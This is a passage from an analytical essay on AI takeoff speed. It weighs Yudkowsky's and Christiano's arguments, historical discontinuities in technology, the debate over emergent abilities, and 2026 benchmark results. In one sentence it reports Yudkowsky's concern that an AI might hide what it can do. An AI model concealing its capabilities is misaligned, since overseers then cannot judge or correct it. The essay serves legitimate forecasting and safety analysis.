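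Yudkowsky sets out this argument and several replies to it. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra, so individual ability must matter too. People may also be only slightly past the threshold, because speech and writing are slow ways to pass on a skill, and the printing press brought large gains long after people had begun to write. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed some important thresholds, but he strongly doubts that none are left.

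The cultural explanation makes a sudden jump somewhat less likely for language models. They learn from a large part of human writing during training, so they had most of this accumulated knowledge well before they could do research. They still lack a reliable way to learn from their own work and keep the result, as the forgetting in SEAL showed. A model that could do this, and share what it learned with thousands of copies, might gain a great deal without becoming larger.

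Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects a related analogy between evolution and AI training. Evolution produced human minds, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution could add them through genes, and some people expect training to produce something inside an AI that similarly outpaces the training. One difference is that genes can't record what an animal learns during its life, so culture filled a very large gap by passing that learning on. Training writes what a model learns directly into its parameters, so it may leave no comparable gap.

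### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects what he calls a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would require growth of 19 per cent a year during those four years, compared with about 3 per cent now, a rate at which the economy doubles in about 25 years. He expects weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before the most powerful ones arrive. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, he still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

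He argues that before anyone builds an extremely useful machine, somebody can usually build a slightly worse one that is still very useful. He applies this to recursive self-improvement. Before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and its developers will already be using it to speed up their work.

Christiano thinks the apparent counterexample of humans and chimpanzees arises because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent technology. A few simple changes might have made them much better at both, but selection would not favor those changes until such abilities helped animals survive and reproduce. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the changing selection pressures argument. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares it to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to hire salespeople,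 then sees sales jump from almost nothing to millions when it finally does. AI companies want useful systems from the start, so they should find the easy improvements early.

This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the chimpanzee example, but AI developers don't select directly for research ability either. They train models to predict text and then to do well on tasks that a computer can score. If good research also depends on something these tasks hardly measure, such as knowing which question to ask, models might lag in it for years and then improve quickly when somebody finds a way to train it. Such a gap is less likely to last if companies are already spending a lot on using AI to do AI research, because they will be looking for whatever holds it back.

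Yudkowsky replies that human abilities turned out to be far more general than the ones evolution selected for. Brains that evolved to make hand axes and outwit other people could also learn to design nuclear power stations. He concludes that a relatively small change in the brain must have made people capable in many fields at once, and that an AI design might have a similar effect. He also doubts that economic growth would give much warning, because regulators could keep useful AI systems off the market for years and an AI might hide what it can do.

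Steady progress can have sudden effects. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Anyone with the right measure would see the same growth rate in both years. So a smooth rise in capability is weaker evidence for a gradual takeoff than it might seem.

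How much a jump speeds up later progress also depends on the size of the system that makes it. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* supposes that each further level of ability takes ten times as much training compute as the last. All the suitable high-end chips in the world in 2023 could have provided about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a day. If the first human-level AI had taken 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, training the next level would have taken ten days on all those chips. If it had taken 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, an AI with all the chips could have gone up two levels in just over a day. A jump is therefore most dangerous when the first system is small, as in Byrnes's scenario.

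### Jumps in the history of technology

Both sides can cite historical examples, so it helps to count how often jumps happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas of technology. For each trend, the researchers extended the earlier rate of progress and calculated how many years early each new record came. If a trend had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, so the new record came 95 years early.

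They counted 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them more than a hundred. But many of the earlier trends were too irregular to be sure that the new record departed from them. Only ten events caused a discontinuity of more than a hundred years that clearly broke from the trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also reports ten such events, though she counts 37 trends.

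| Measure | Event | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per weight of explosive | First nuclear weapons | About 7,000 |
| Speed of a message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes | About 1,000 |
| Size of ships | The *Great Eastern* | About 400, or 11 to 13 |
| Errors in image recognition | AlexNet, 2012 | Under 10 |
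| Rating of the best chess program | None between 1984 and 2018 | Under 10 |

The size of a jump depends on the trend it is compared with and on what is measured. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate had been rising. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the energy they released for their cost.

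Large jumps happen, but they are uncommon. About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear discontinuity, and only 1.4 per cent of new data points produced one. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. *a prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate count that found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If about a third of those met the stricter standard, as the paper assumes, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

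Neither of the two AI trends had a discontinuity of more than ten years, which gives some support to Christiano. However, the image-recognition comparison used only two years of earlier data, and ten years is a high threshold for a field as fast as AI. A model that suddenly made two years of progress would not count as a discontinuity in this survey, but it could put one company far ahead of the rest.

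### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected many cases in which language models seemed to gain an ability abruptly as they got larger. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

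A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring created many of these jumps. An answer to an addition problem usually counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a model can get steadily better at each digit while its score stays close to zero. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is p<sup>n</sup>.

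| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 11 per cent | Almost never |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

A small increase in the success rate per step, from 95 to 99 per cent, raises the overall success rate from 60 to 90 per cent over ten steps and about sixtyfold over a hundred. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly right answers, the models' arithmetic scores improved smoothly with size. The team also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

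Scoring probably doesn't explain the whole jump. If the sums have three-digit answers and errors in each digit are independent, a score of 10 per cent means that the smaller GPT-3 model got 46 per cent of the digits right, and a score of 80 per cent means that the larger one got 93 per cent right. Errors per digit fell more than sevenfold with about thirteen times as many parameters. By Hoffmann's formula, that increase would reduce the part of the loss due to limited parameters only about 2.4-fold. The improvement in arithmetic was therefore less sudden than the scores suggest, but still much faster than the general improvement in predicting text.

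A sudden rise in the score can also matter in practice, because an employer gains little from an AI that gets nine steps of a ten-step job right if the one mistake ruins the result. Partial scores, such as accuracy per step, still help developers roughly predict when a model will be able to do longer jobs. If errors are independent, a model has an even chance of completing about 14 steps at 95 per cent accuracy, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

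Errors in real work aren't independent, though. In their 2025 experiments with running totals, Sinha and colleagues found that a model was more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contained its own earlier mistakes. Making the model larger did not fix this, but letting it reason before answering largely did. Such an improvement could make a model much better at long tasks without changing its size.

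Some of the apparent thresholds may not depend on size itself. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared them at points where they had the same loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Models with equal loss scored about the same on other tests. On some tests, including MMLU, they did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when Du's team used a smoother score. Since a small model can make up for its size by training on more text, such a threshold doesn't correspond to a single number of parameters.

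Random variation between training runs can also make capability appear to jump at a certain size. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers many times, changing only the random numbers used in training. On artificial tasks with longer inputs than the models had trained on, some models succeeded and others of the same size failed. The chance of success changed gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump. Companies usually train only one model at their largest size, so they can't easily tell whether a jump is due to size or chance.

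Bojie Li's test of obscure facts covered a much wider range of model sizes, and scores rose steadily with size, with no general jump. But it tested memory, and nobody has published a comparable test of the ability to do AI research.

### Two records from 2026

The fastest recent rise in scores was on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles that the Tiny Recursive Model solved. The solver has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment by trying actions in it, and people can solve every environment in the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 0.50 per cent for the models available when the foundation released the test in March 2026. The foundation then reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The September score comes from the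 foundation's standard scaffold, which it considers the fairest way to compare companies.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no such leap. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the best model of August 2025, GPT-5, at 150 and Astra at 167, a gain of about 16 points a year. A longer Epoch comparison, using data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. At these rates, the index would have risen by only 7 or 8 points in the six months when ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds.

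Both results can be true because scores on a single test usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the test is too hard, rise quickly when models reach the right level, and flatten out near 100 per cent. A common way to straighten such a curve is to plot the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. For the best ARC-AGI-3 score, this was −5.3 in March, −0.8 in late July and 0.5 in early September. On this scale, the best score improved at a nearly constant rate of about 1 a month across both periods.

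If the index rose by 8 points in the same six months, each point roughly doubled the odds on ARC-AGI-3. The test would be unusually sensitive to general ability, but the rise in scores wouldn't require a sudden change in the models. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and the first is so close to zero that solving a few more puzzles would have changed its logarithm noticeably. The test is too new to have an earlier trend, so AI Impacts' method of calculating a discontinuity in years doesn't work here. ARC-AGI-3's designers looked for problems that current models couldn't solve, so scores started low and had more room to rise rapidly.

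The index has the opposite weakness, because it averages over so many abilities that a jump in one that mattered for self-improvement might barely affect it. Its steady rise is good evidence against a sudden jump in general ability, but weaker evidence about AI research in particular. A steady rise can also be fast. Epoch estimates that the index has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than it did before, which is a change in the rate of progress rather than a jump.

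Neither record shows what happens when only the number of parameters changes. The best ARC-AGI-3 models came from different companies, which don't publish model sizes, and the models also differed in training data, training methods and how much they reasoned before acting. Scores also depended heavily on the scaffold. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one scaffold and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The parameters were the same in both tests, so the 37-point gain didn't come from a change in size.

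To isolate the effect of size, a developer would need to train models that differed only in their number of parameters, with several random starts at each size, and test them on the same research tasks with the same scaffold. If every model were trained on the same text, the larger ones would be undertrained by Hoffmann's rule, but if the larger ones were given more text, size would no longer be the only difference. The experiment would also be very expensive at the largest sizes, where a jump in research ability would matter most.
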